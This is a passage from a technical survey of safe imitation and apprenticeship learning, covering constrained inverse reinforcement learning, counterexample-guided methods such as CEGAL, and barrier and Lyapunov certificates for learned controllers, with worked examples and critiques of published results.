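| Always fast | 33.3% | 2.70 |
| Always slow | 20.0% | 5.26 |
| Choose one of these by a coin toss at the start | 26.7% | 3.98 |
| Memoryless, fast with probability 0.25 at each step | 26.7% | 4.26 |

The third row is the average of the first two, and no memoryless policy achieves it. The only memoryless policy with the same probability of falling spends longer in the aisle, so the combinations that memoryless policies can achieve form a curve rather than a convex region. A policy that knows the time step can match the coin toss by moving fast with probability 0.5 at step 0, 0.44 at step 1, 0.38 at step 2 and so on.

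Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, use two occupancy measures for such problems, a discounted one for the reward and another for the LTL formula. Each satisfies linear constraints, but both must come from the same policy, so they must give each action the same share in every state: x(s, a) · y(s) = y(s, a) · x(s), where x and y are the two measures and x(s) and y(s) are their totals over all actions in s. This equation is nonlinear because it multiplies unknowns by each other. The paper links the two measures with binary variables instead, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Such programs can take exponential time to solve.

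Partial observation causes the same difficulty, and adding the time step does not remove it. If the agent observes the same z in two cells, the policy must use the same action probabilities σ(a | z) in both. The occupancy of each state-action pair is then y(s) · σ(a | z), which is again a product of unknowns.

### Task-guided inverse reinforcement learning

*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) addresses this partially observed case. It assumes the transition and observation probabilities are known. The learner should match the expert's feature expectations and satisfy an LTL formula with at least a given probability.

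Of the policies that match, Djeumou and colleagues choose the one with the highest discounted causal entropy, which is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s). This makes the policy as random as the matching allows. "Causal" means that each action's probability depends only on the past. If the state is fully observed, the problem stays convex with this choice because the entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for a broad class of terms like this entropy in MDPs with cost limits.

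Maximizing entropy does not by itself make a policy safe. In the two-corridor example with only the goal feature, every policy matches the expert on that feature, and the one with the highest entropy enters the hazard half of the time. Adding a 10% limit lowers this probability to q = 0.1, the highest value the limit allows.

To match the features, the algorithm gives each one a multiplier θ, which also serves as its weight in the learned reward. It alternates between computing the policy that maximises entropy plus reward and updating the weights:

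θ ← θ − η · (learner's feature expectations − expert's feature expectations)

Here η is a step size. If the learner encounters a feature more often than the expert does, that feature's weight falls. Without a safety limit, matching an expert with q = 0.3 in the two-corridor example gives the hazard a weight of −0.94.

Djeumou and colleagues represent the specification as an automaton, combine its states with those of the model, and find the combined states from which the specification is certain to be satisfied. The probability of satisfying the specification is the probability of reaching one of these states, which they calculate with a separate, undiscounted occupancy measure. They can also give the policy a small memory by adding memory states to the model.

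Computing the policy for given weights is the non-convex part. The algorithm handles it by sequential convex programming:

1. Replace each product of unknowns with a linear approximation around the current policy. If the current factors are 0.5 and 0.4 and the new ones are 0.6 and 0.5, the approximation gives 0.29 instead of 0.30.
2. Solve the resulting linear program. A trust region limits how far each action probability may move, initially to about 1%, and penalised slack variables ensure that the program has a solution.
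3. Verify the result by computing the new policy's true occupancy measures from the flow equations.
4. Accept the policy if its true objective is at least as good as before, and enlarge the trust region. Otherwise, keep the old policy and shrink the region.

The verification step prevents approximation errors from accumulating, but the method can stop at a local optimum, so it may fail to find a safe policy even when one exists. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method can handle models with tens of thousands of states.

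### Results in a maze

One test used a maze with 14 cells. The agent saw only the walls around it, so several cells looked the same. Its moves failed with probability 0.1, and the specification required the agent to avoid the bad cells with probability at least 0.9. The expert either had the same limited view or saw the whole state. The table shows how much reward the learner lost by imitating the expert that saw the whole state instead of the one with the limited view.

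| Learned policy | Without the specification | With the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 57% | almost none |
| With 10 memory states | 18% | almost none |

A fully informed expert can act differently in two cells that look identical to the learner, so the learner cannot copy the expert exactly. The specification gave the learner information that the demonstrations did not. But these figures measure reward, not how often the policies entered a bad cell.

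In a harder task, an agent had to reach an exit without being detected by two moving guards. Without the specification, the learner avoided the guards but did not learn the task. When the specification required a probability above 0.98 of staying undetected until reaching the exit, the learner found a policy that Djeumou and colleagues describe as optimal.

Djeumou and colleagues also simulated a ground robot that had to avoid gravel until it reached its goal, with probability at least 0.9. The learner avoided the gravel only when it was given this specification. Under the standard meaning of "until", the formula also requires the robot to reach the goal, although they state that it does not necessarily do so.

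### A penalty in place of a limit

This algorithm allows violations of the specification but penalizes them. If the probability falls short of the required value, a slack variable makes up the difference, and the objective subtracts 10 times that difference. The verification step computes the true probability but uses the same penalty, so it can accept a policy that violates the specification.

In the two-corridor example, the learner can end up with the expert's violation probability even when that exceeds the limit. Suppose the hazard is a feature, the expert has q = 0.3 and the limit is 10%. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and finds q = 0.1. The learner's hazard feature is then 0.18 below the expert's, so each update raises the hazard's weight. Once the weight passes about 8.7, the learned reward for entering the hazard outweighs the penalty, and q begins to rise. The updates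 settle only when the features match, at a weight of about 10.2 and q = 0.3, which is three times the limit.

A larger penalty only raises the weight at which this happens. With a strict limit, q would stay at 0.1 while the weight grew forever, because no safe policy matches the features. Stopping early could also return a safe policy, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this. The problem arises whenever the learner can match the features only by breaking the specification.

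A designer therefore has to compute the probability that the returned policy satisfies the formula and compare it with the requirement. Once the policy is fixed, this only requires solving a system of linear equations, even where finding the policy was a non-convex problem.

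## Using a model checker inside apprenticeship learning

Zhou and Li's method for safety-aware apprenticeship learning, which met both limits in the grid world, is called counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning (CEGAL). It extends Abbeel and Ng's search with a model checker that tests every policy the search proposes. When a policy fails, the runs that prove the violation become examples of what to avoid. The model checker derives these runs from the model, so nobody has to demonstrate a failure.

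### The algorithm

CEGAL starts from a policy π₀ that already meets the specification. This can be the safest policy, which a model checker can compute, or a safe but useless one, such as staying in the starting cell of the grid.

The algorithm keeps a set of safe policies, initially only π₀, and a set of counterexamples, initially empty. It weights imitation by k, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 1. The lower bound on k, k_min, starts at 0.

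1. If π₀ is within ε of the expert, return it. Otherwise run ordinary apprenticeship learning and take the resulting policy as the first candidate.
2. Compute the candidate's violation probability with the model checker.
3. If the candidate meets the specification and is within ε of the expert, return it. If it meets the specification but is farther away, add it to the safe policies, raise k_min to the current k, and reset k to 1.
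4. If the candidate breaks the specification, generate a counterexample and add it to the collection. If k − k_min is at most a small tolerance σ, stop and return the safe policy closest to the expert. Otherwise lower k to α · k_min + (1 − α) · k.
5. Find new reward weights w, as described below. The optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s) is the next candidate. Return to step 2.

Zhou and Li set α to 0.5, so each failure moves k halfway towards k_min. They set σ to 0.00001 and allowed at most 50 rounds.

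Step 5 solves this problem:

maximise k · s + (1 − k) · t

subject to

- ‖w‖ ≤ 1
- w · (μ_E − μ_π) ≥ s for every safe policy π
- w · (μ_π − μ_c) ≥ t for every safe policy π and every counterexample c

Under the reward w · φ(s), the margin s is how far the expert outscores the best safe policy found so far, and the margin t is how far the worst safe policy outscores the highest-scoring counterexample. With k = 1, the problem is the same as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, except that it includes only safe policies. Lowering k puts more weight on finding a reward that ranks the counterexamples below the safe policies. The problem is convex, and standard solvers can solve it in polynomial time.

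### Turning a counterexample into features

A counterexample is a set of runs, so the algorithm needs a vector μ_c that summarises it. Zhou and Li call this vector the expected features of the set but do not specify how to weight the runs. The natural choice is to average the runs' discounted feature sums, weighted by probability.

The delivery robot's counterexample from the first section had three runs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.07 and 0.049. If the feature is "in the aisle" and γ = 0.9, the discounted sums of these runs are 1, 1.9 and 2.71. Their weighted average is

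(0.1 · 1 + 0.07 · 1.9 + 0.049 · 2.71) / 0.219 ≈ 1.67

The policy's own feature expectation is 2.70. The counterexample's value is lower because its runs are short.

Zhou and Li define a counterexample's runs as ending at the first unsafe state, which can distort the learned reward in tasks that continue after a violation. With γ = 0.99, a feature that always equals 1 has a discounted sum of 100 over an endless run but only 6.8 over seven steps. The algorithm may therefore separate safe policies from counterexamples by run length rather than by the hazard. An implementer can avoid this by continuing each run under the same policy before computing its features.

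Counterexamples also take a lot of computation when the limit is high, because it takes many runs to exceed it. Zhou and Li suggest using a lower limit for this step, which keeps only the most probable runs. For the delivery robot, a counterexample with a limit of 0.05 would need only the run in which the robot falls at once.

### CEGAL in the two-corridor example

Suppose again that the expert takes the hazardous corridor 30% of the time, the limit is 10% and ε is 0.1. The initial policy π₀ always takes the safe corridor and is 0.27 from the expert. Every policy has the same goal feature, so the next candidate depends only on whether the reward weight on the hazard is positive or negative. Once the algorithm has a counterexample, that weight has the same sign as

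0.27k − 0.9(1 − k)

With k = 1, this is positive, so the candidate always takes the hazardous corridor and fails the check. The algorithm lowers k to 0.5, which gives −0.315, and the new candidate takes the safe corridor. It passes but is still 0.27 from the expert, so k_min rises to 0.5 and k returns to 1. Over the next rounds, k_min rises to 0.75, then to 0.766, and approaches 0.769, where the expression is zero. After about 100 rounds, a candidate fails when k is within σ of k_min, and the algorithm returns π₀.

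The closest safe policy has q = 0.1 and is only 0.18 from the expert. CEGAL cannot find it because it searches only deterministic policies.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhou and Li's Theorem 1 states that if π₀ meets the specification, CEGAL returns a policy that meets the specification and is no farther from the expert than π₀. To prove it, consider each way the algorithm can stop:

- **It returns π₀ at the start.** Both claims are then immediate.
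- **It returns a candidate within ε of the expert.** The candidate has just passed the check. The algorithm did not return π₀ at the start, so π₀ is more than ε from the expert and the candidate is closer.
- **It returns the closest safe policy because k is within σ of k_min.** Only policies that passed the check enter the collection. It also contains π₀, so its closest member cannot be farther from the expert than π₀.

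The proof uses neither the counterexamples nor the weight k. A program that proposed policies at random, checked each one and kept the safe one closest to the expert would have the same guarantee. Safety comes entirely from the model checker, and the counterexamples only guide the search.

The theorem guarantees very little about closeness, because it allows the algorithm to return π₀, however poorly π₀ performs the task. Zhou and Li point out that this can happen because no policy is both safe and ε-close, but the two-corridor example shows that it can also happen when a closer safe policy exists. The theorem does not bound the gap between the returned policy and the best safe policy, which the convex program in the previous section can compute.

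### Does the algorithm always stop?

Each failure multiplies k − k_min by 1 − α. With Zhou and Li's settings, 18 failures in a row are enough to stop the algorithm. Each time a candidate passes, k_min rises by at least (1 − α)σ, or 0.000005, so it can rise at most 200,000 times before it reaches 1. Adding up the failures between these increases gives a worst case of about 3.2 million rounds.

Once k_min is 1, the next failure ends the search. Until then, the algorithm behaves like ordinary apprenticeship learning, and Zhou and Li rely on Abbeel and Ng's convergence proof for this phase. That proof is about mixtures of policies, but CEGAL tests only whether the latest single policy is within ε of the expert.

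The difference can keep the algorithm running forever. Suppose the expert in the two-corridor example takes each corridor half the time and the specification permits both. Both deterministic policies pass the check, but each is 0.45 from the expert, so with ε = 0.1 neither stopping condition ever holds. An implementation therefore needs either a cap on the number of rounds, which Zhou and Li used, or Abbeel and Ng's margin test. If it then returns the closest safe policy found, Theorem 1 still holds.

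### Good policies that the search misses

Every candidate is a deterministic policy that is optimal for some reward linear in the features. The feature expectations of all policies form a region, and those of the candidates lie on its boundary, generally at its corners. The search can therefore miss even a policy that copies the expert exactly.

For example, suppose the two-corridor case has a third corridor, and the hazard feature is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three corridors. The expert always takes the middle one, which the specification permits. A positive weight on the hazard feature makes the most hazardous corridor optimal, and a negative weight makes the least hazardous one optimal. The middle corridor is optimal only if the weight is zero, when all three are tied. A separate feature for the middle corridor would solve this problem, but a designer may not know in advance which features are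 missing.

A designer can recover some of the missed policies by mixing the candidates afterwards. The search has already computed the feature expectations μᵢ and violation probability pᵢ of each candidate, including those that failed. It remains to choose the probability λᵢ of drawing candidate i at the start of a run:

minimise ‖ Σᵢ λᵢ μᵢ − μ_E ‖ subject to Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ ≤ p, Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 and λᵢ ≥ 0

This small convex problem never gives a worse result than CEGAL, because putting all the probability on CEGAL's output is one of the options. In the two-corridor example with a 10% limit, it gives the exact optimum, q = 0.1. One run in ten then follows a policy that on its own would fail the check, which some designers may not accept.

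### Balancing a pole

In the cart-and-pole task, a run lasts at most 200 steps. All 2,000 demonstrations kept the pole up for the full run without a violation. Zhou and Li used the safest policy as π₀, although it lets the pole fall.

| Policy | Violation probability in the model | Average steps in the simulator | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained imitation | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | – |
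| CEGAL, limit 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| CEGAL, limit 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| CEGAL, limit 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| CEGAL, limit 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| CEGAL, limit 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

With a 10% limit on the violation probability, CEGAL reduced it from 49.1% to 7.2% and kept 82% of the steps. The violation probabilities apply only to the sampled MDP, while the step counts are averages over 5,000 simulator runs. Zhou and Li do not report how often the policies broke the rule in the simulator. A later section considers how model errors affect such results.

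The results do not change steadily with the limit, since the policy learned with a 10% limit is both safer and better at balancing the pole than the one learned with a 30% limit. Any policy that meets a 10% limit also meets a 30% limit, so the search with the looser limit missed a better policy. That policy was not necessarily closer to the expert, because CEGAL minimises the distance between a policy's feature expectations and the expert's rather than maximising steps.

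The run with a 5% limit used all 50 rounds, so the 50-round cap may have stopped it before it found a better policy. The policy it returned has a violation probability of 0.04%, which leaves almost all of the permitted risk unused. Randomly choosing the 10%-limit policy in 69% of episodes and the 5%-limit policy in the rest would give a violation probability just under 5% and keep the pole up for about 120 steps on average instead of 83.

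### Driving out of a valley

In the mountain-car task, a car must reach the top of the right-hand hill within 66 steps, and fewer steps are better. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to build up momentum by driving back and forth. The specification limits the probability of driving towards either edge at a speed of 0.04 or more when close to that edge. The 2,000 demonstrations obeyed the speed limit and took 40 steps on average.

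| Policy | Violation probability in the model | Average steps in the simulator | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained imitation | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | never finishes | – |
| CEGAL, limit 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
| CEGAL, limit 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| CEGAL, limit 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| CEGAL, limit 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| CEGAL, limit 20% | 4.9% | never finishes | 40 |

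The unconstrained learner drove fast all the way up the left-hand hill to gain energy and broke the speed limit. It had not come within ε of the expert after 50 rounds.

With a 20% limit, CEGAL returned a policy that never gets the car to the top. The failure came from the search, because the policy learned with a 30% limit has a violation probability of 18.9%, which also meets the 20% limit, and it gets the car to the top in 64 steps. Zhou and Li instead attribute the failure to greater caution under a stricter limit. A designer using CEGAL should run it with several limits and consider every policy found along the way.

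### Running time

Zhou and Li measured the average time per round on grid worlds of increasing size, using a desktop computer with four processor cores.

| States | Computing the policy | Computing its features | Model checking | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s | 1.39 s | 0.014 s |
| 256 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s | 1.43 s | 0.014 s |
| 1,024 | 0.07 s | 0.08 s | 3.12 s | 0.035 s |
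| 4,096 | 6.52 s | 25.88 s | 22.88 s | 1.59 s |

At 4,096 states, a round takes about 57 seconds, and 50 rounds take about 47 minutes. The fourfold increase from 1,024 states makes each round about 17 times slower. Generating the counterexample takes the least time at every size.

### Later methods that use a model checker

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extends CEGAL to several agents by treating their joint position as a single state, and it checks each agent's policy against the specification. Zhao restates Zhou and Li's theorem for this setting but does not prove it.

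The experimental results do not match the theorem. Two agents crossed an eight-by-eight grid without interacting, and each was allowed at most a 25% probability of entering the unsafe area. The check reduced their probabilities from 92% and 87% to 34% and 26%, which are still above the limit. A safe initial policy was available, since the agents could stay in their starting cell. A correct implementation starting from that policy could not have returned policies that failed the check, so either the implementation or the reported probabilities must be inconsistent with the algorithm as described.

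Joint states also multiply quickly. Two agents on a 16-by-16 grid have 65,536 joint states, and each round took about 106 minutes.

Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use a model checker to turn a planning program into a verified controller for a partially observed task. The planner takes the expert's place. It chooses good actions by simulating possible futures, but it has no safety guarantee and can be slow to run. The method learns a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and chooses its action from the current memory state and observation:

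1. Ask the planner what it would do after various sequences of observations and actions, and build a controller that generalises from the answers.
2. Use a model checker to compute the probability that the controller stays safe forever. If this is above the required threshold, return the controller.
3. Otherwise, search the violating runs for a point where the controller and the planner would act differently. Add the planner's choice at that point to the data, and return to step 1.

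In one example, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1. A controller with four memory states moves right three times and then alternates between two safe cells. All three moves succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the robot then stays safe forever.

The method returns only controllers that have passed the check, so its safety guarantee is as strong as CEGAL's and covers an unlimited number of steps. The method does not test closeness separately, so it accepts a controller that differs from the planner as long as the controller is safe enough.

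The method may never return a controller, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a partially observed task has a safe enough policy. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that it finishes if the planner's own policy meets the specification and a finite-state controller can represent that policy. If the planner makes the same unsafe choices as the controller, the runs that violate the specification contain no disagreement to learn from. In tests, a prototype solved some problems that were difficult for existing verification tools.

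*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) uses counterexamples without an expert. The agent learns from a reward in an unknown environment and builds a simplified model as it explores. When the risk in this model is too high, the agent practises avoiding violations in a simulator made from the small part of the model that contains them. This reduced violations during exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard algorithms. The method does not guarantee that the agent meets the risk limit.

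### Searching for failures instead of proving safety

Model checkers of this kind need a finite model, so methods for continuous systems often use falsification instead. *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia, 2019) learns a simple policy from a computationally demanding controller that plans ahead at every step. The specification requires the system to reach a goal region from every permitted starting state.

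The expert provides a set of acceptable actions for each state rather than a single one. The planner assigns each state a remaining cost, which falls as the system approaches the goal. An action is acceptable if it lowers this cost at no less than a fraction λ of the rate of the expert's own action. If the expert lowers the cost by 10 per second and λ = 0.1, any action that lowers it by at least 1 per second is acceptable.

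A policy that always chooses acceptable actions reaches the goal, so every failed run contains a state in which the policy chose an unacceptable action. The learner finds such a state, adds the set of acceptable actions in that state as a constraint, and looks for a policy that satisfies all the constraints so far.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that if the loop ends successfully, the policy meets the specification. The proof assumes a verifier that never accepts a bad policy, and no algorithm can verify every nonlinear system. In practice, they search for failures from at least a million starting states and conclude that the policy "likely satisfies" the property if they find none. If the starting states were independent random samples, a million successes would show with 95% confidence that the policy fails from at most about three in a million starting states, but the specification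 allows no failures.

*Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dang, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop to train a neural network. A search program looks for runs where the network violates an STL formula. The expert then takes over from selected states along those runs, and its actions become new training data. The method resembles DAgger, but it consults the expert only where the network's failures lead to new parts of the state space.

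The experiment used a simulated flying robot that had to settle near a target point. It varied how quickly the robot had to settle and how close to the target it had to stay, and measured the range of these requirements that the network and the expert each failed. The range that the network failed was 2.12 times as large as the expert's after one round of training and 1.25 times as large after five. The network overshot the target less than the expert did but had more trouble staying close to it. Six rounds took about two hours.

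The method does not prove that the network is safe. At best, the search finds no counterexample. The method can also stop because the remaining counterexamples add no new training data, in which case the network still fails in known situations.

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, get their negative examples from people instead of from a search program. They score each demonstration with signal temporal logic (STL) formulas. A good demonstration adds reward along its path, and a bad one adds penalties at the states where it breaks a safety rule. During training, an episode ends as soon as the agent breaks a safety rule.

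The method by Puranic and colleagues needed three demonstrations, one of them bad, on a five-by-five grid, while a standard method for inferring rewards needed about 70 good ones. The comparison favours their method because it also received the rules as formulas. They note that they would ideally verify the final policy, but they only test it.

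## Training a controller together with a proof of safety

A pendulum's angle or a car's position can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot list the states of such a system. A certificate removes the need for a list by assigning a number to every state. If this number changes in the right way at every step, the controller is safe in every run, however long.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

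A barrier function h is at least 0 in a chosen set of safe states and negative everywhere else. If the controller takes the system from every state with h ≥ 0 to a state with h ≥ 0, then a run that starts in the safe set is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step. Proving safety requires checking only a single step, but from every state in the set.

For example, a cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a platform. Its offset x changes at each step to

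x′ = 1.1x + 2u

where u is the controller's action. If the controller does nothing, the offset grows by 10% per step. An expert chooses u = −0.075x, which gives x′ = 0.95x. With the barrier function h(x) = 1 − |x|, the next value of h is 1 − 0.95|x|. This is at least 0.05 everywhere on the platform, so the cart never falls off.

In continuous time, the condition limits how fast h may fall: dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the boundary of the safe set, but at the boundary h can no longer fall.

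The safe set must also leave out states from which failure is inevitable, such as when a car is too close to a tree to brake in time.

A Lyapunov function V is 0 at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step until the system reaches the target. It proves that the system converges to the target. For the cart, V(x) = x² works, because each step multiplies it by 0.9025. A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. Since V never rises, a run that starts with V ≤ c never leaves the region where V ≤ c. If that whole region is safe, h = c − V is a barrier function.

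### How accurate the imitator has to be

Suppose the expert meets the barrier condition with a margin m, so that its action in any safe state leads to a state with h ≥ m. Suppose also that changing the action by one unit changes the next value of h by at most L. If the imitator's action is within m/L of the expert's in every safe state, then

h(next state) ≥ m − L · (m/L) = 0

and the imitator is safe too. The cart has m = 0.05 and L = 2, so the imitator's action may be off by up to 0.025. At the edge of the platform, an error of 0.03 in the wrong direction would move the cart to 1.01 metres.

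Unlike the coupling bound, this tolerance does not shrink as runs get longer. The imitator may drift far from the expert's path, because it has a nearly correct action everywhere in the safe set. The lower bounds for continuous actions do not apply, since they concern learners that see only the expert's own runs.

However, the error has to be small in every safe state, and training only minimises its average. Suppose an imitator copies the cart's expert perfectly except within 1 millimetre of either edge, where it does nothing. Its average error over the platform is about 0.000075, more than 300 times smaller than the tolerance, but a cart that starts that close to an edge still falls off at the first step.

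A bound on the error at sampled states can be extended to all safe states if the samples are dense enough and the error changes smoothly. If every safe state is within r of a sample, the error at the samples is at most e, and the error changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the error at any safe state is at most e + Kr. With e = 0.005 and K = 2, a tolerance of 0.025 requires r = 0.01. If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and distance is the largest difference in any one variable, the number of samples needed is 100 for one variable, 10,000 for two, 100 million for four and a trillion for six.

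In continuous time, sampling near the set's boundary is enough, because a run cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary. This reduces the dimension of the sampling problem by one.

### Imitating an expert that keeps a reserve

*End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) builds the safety margin into the expert. At every moment, the expert replaces an ordinary controller's proposed action with the nearest one that meets a stricter barrier condition. A neural network then learns to produce the expert's actions from camera images by plain behaviour cloning.

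The stricter condition keeps several amounts in reserve. One is φz², where z measures how strongly the action affects h and φ is a setting. Others allow for the distance between the current state and the nearest demonstrated one. The theorem makes three assumptions about the training:

- Every point on the boundary of the safe set is within r₁ of a demonstrated state.
- In the demonstrated states, the network's action is within M of the expert's.
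- In a strip of width r₂ around the boundary, the network's action changes by at most K per unit of change in the state.

Anywhere in the strip, the network's action is then within E = M + K(r₁ + r₂) of the expert's action at some demonstrated state. This error can lower dh/dt by up to zE. Subtracting the reserve φz² leaves a shortfall of at most E²/(4φ) for any z, though the theorem uses the looser bound E²/(2φ). If α(h) = h, then h never falls below −E²/(2φ), which is −0.01 for φ = 2 and E = 0.2.

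The system may therefore leave the original safe set slightly, so the designer should draw that set slightly inside the real limits. The theorem also assumes that the expert can meet the stricter condition, which may be impossible if the motors are weak.

Cosner and colleagues tested a network of about 3.4 million parameters on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car on a track. From a grid of starting states, the pendulum's lowest h was 0.028 over one second and the car's was 0.030 over three seconds, so neither left its safe set. The ordinary controller that the expert corrects drove the car off the track. They did not train a network to imitate that controller, so the tests don't separate the effect of the robust expert from the effect of the training.

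Cosner and colleagues also do not report how much imitation accuracy was lost. The networks often followed quite different paths from the expert's, which is unsurprising because the demonstrations covered only the boundary. The theorem probably does not apply to the car, because the researchers chose reserves they describe as likely much smaller than the proof requires.

### Matrix inequalities during training

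In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) prove safety for a whole region of states without sampling it. Their method requires a linear system, x′ = Ax + Bu, and uses a Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. The region where V ≤ 1 is therefore an ellipsoid, which must fit inside the safety limits.

The difficulty is that the neurons are not linear. For a trained network, the method deals with them as follows.

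1. Use the safety limits to bound the input v of every neuron. If v is between −1 and 1, for example, the neuron's output tanh(v) lies between 0.76v and v.
2. Allow each neuron to be any function between its two lines.
3. Find a matrix P for which V falls at every step for all such functions. This is a linear matrix inequality, which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to have only negative eigenvalues. Finding P is a convex problem.

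Every run that starts in the ellipsoid then stays within the safety limits and converges to the target.

The problem is no longer convex if the network's weights are also unknown. Yin and colleagues change variables to make the inequality convex again, but the new variables depend nonlinearly on the weights. Their algorithm alternates between training the network and computing the certificate, and penalizes any mismatch between the two. They optimize for both accurate imitation and a large ellipsoid.

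The algorithm stops when the mismatch is small, but the certificate is valid only if it is zero. The remaining mismatch was 0.17 for a pendulum and 0.14 and 0.08 in two tests with a car. A designer should therefore put the final weights back into the original inequality and solve for P again.

Yin and colleagues show the loss of imitation accuracy only in plots. In the car tests, they multiplied the weight on the ellipsoid's size by five. By their figures, this increased the ellipsoid's volume by about 10% and moved the steering further from the expert's. In a test with a model aircraft, the learned controllers had larger certified regions than the expert.

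The car has four state variables, and its network has 20 neurons. Doubling the number of neurons would roughly quadruple the number of unknowns and make the certificate step about 64 times slower. The proof also applies only to the linear model. For the pendulum, the safety limits extend to 2.5 radians from upright, where the effect of gravity in the linear model is four times its true value.

*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar inequality for a small physical car, again with four state variables. The expert plans several steps ahead by minimizing an objective. The training loss measures how far the learner's steering is from the expert's, and also how much the learner's action would raise that objective if the expert then took over. A penalty that grows without limit as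 the weights approach the edge of the certified region keeps them away from it.

However, their inequality allows each neuron to be any function between 0 and v, including one that always outputs 0. If every neuron does this, the car never corrects its steering, so if it starts to one side of the lane's centre, it stays there. So no plain feedforward network can satisfy the inequality for this car model, whatever its weights. A valid certificate needs either tighter bounds, like those of Yin and colleagues, or a fixed linear steering term added to the network.

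### A policy that always moves downhill

Abyaneh, Sosa Guzmán and Lin (2024), in *Globally Stable Neural Imitation Policies*, make stability part of the policy's structure. Their method, SNDS (Stable Neural Dynamical Systems), trains two networks together. One proposes a velocity g(x) for the robot, and the other computes a Lyapunov function v(x). The robot moves with velocity

g − ∇v · max(0, ∇v · g) / ‖∇v‖²

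where ∇v is the direction in which v rises fastest. If the proposed velocity points uphill, the formula removes the uphill part.

Abyaneh and colleagues state that every run then converges to the target, for any two networks. But the formula only ensures that v does not rise. Suppose v(x) = ‖x‖² and the first network proposes g(x) = x, which points directly away from the target. The formula removes the entire velocity, so the robot never moves. Replacing max(0, ∇v · g) with max(0, ∇v · g + cv), for a small positive c, would make v fall at a rate of at least cv.

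The definition of v has a second gap. The function v is the sum of a convex function, shifted to be 0 at the target, and a small multiple of the squared distance from the target. If the convex function's lowest point is not at the target, v can be negative there, and the robot may head for the wrong place. Setting negative values of the shifted function to 0 would prevent this. With both changes, the guarantee of convergence holds in any number of dimensions.

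The experiments used recorded handwriting movements. SNDS reproduced most of them more accurately than the comparison methods, including behaviour cloning, but had larger errors on a few. Ensuring stability therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only a little, though again the results appear only as plots. Far from the demonstrations, cloned policies could move away from the target, while SNDS returned to it. Abyaneh and colleagues also used a policy trained on one demonstration to control a real robot arm.

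Convergence does not imply that the robot avoids obstacles on the way. The authors leave obstacles and joint limits to future work.

### Stable experts need fewer demonstrations

Stability also affects how much data imitation needs. Suppose each step under the expert's control multiplies the distance between any two runs by 0.9, and the imitator's mistakes add at most e to that distance at each step. The imitator's distance from the expert's run then never exceeds e + 0.9e + 0.81e + … = 10e, however long the run is.

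Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into a bound on the number of demonstrations. They measure the expert's stability with a number a, which is 1 if runs converge exponentially, as above, and larger if they converge more slowly. For behaviour cloning that also has to produce a stable policy, the number of demonstrations needed for a total imitation error of ε over T steps grows in proportion to

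T^(2a(1 − 1/a²)) / ε^(2a)

For a = 1, this is 1/ε², so the length of the task does not matter. For a = 2, it is T³/ε⁴, so doubling the length requires eight times as many demonstrations. The theorem bounds the average error over starting states, so it does not prove that every run is safe.

An example shows why the learned policy has to be stable too. Two state variables double at every step unless the controller cancels them, and the expert cancels both at once. Each of m demonstrations starts with only one variable nonzero, which is the second with probability 1/m and the first otherwise. For large m, there is about a 37% chance that no demonstration starts with the second variable nonzero. A clone can then fit the data perfectly while ignoring that variable. If the variable is nonzero when the clone is in control, it grows by a factor of about a million in 20 steps.

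Tu and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated system with ten state variables, using 250 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The table shows the median distance between the learner's and the expert's final states, for learners trained with and without a penalty for instability.

| Stability parameter a | Cloning | Cloning with penalty | DAgger | DAgger with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.335 | 0.149 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
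| 4 | 1.128 | 0.829 | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| 6 | 2.067 | 1.899 | 0.948 | 0.992 |

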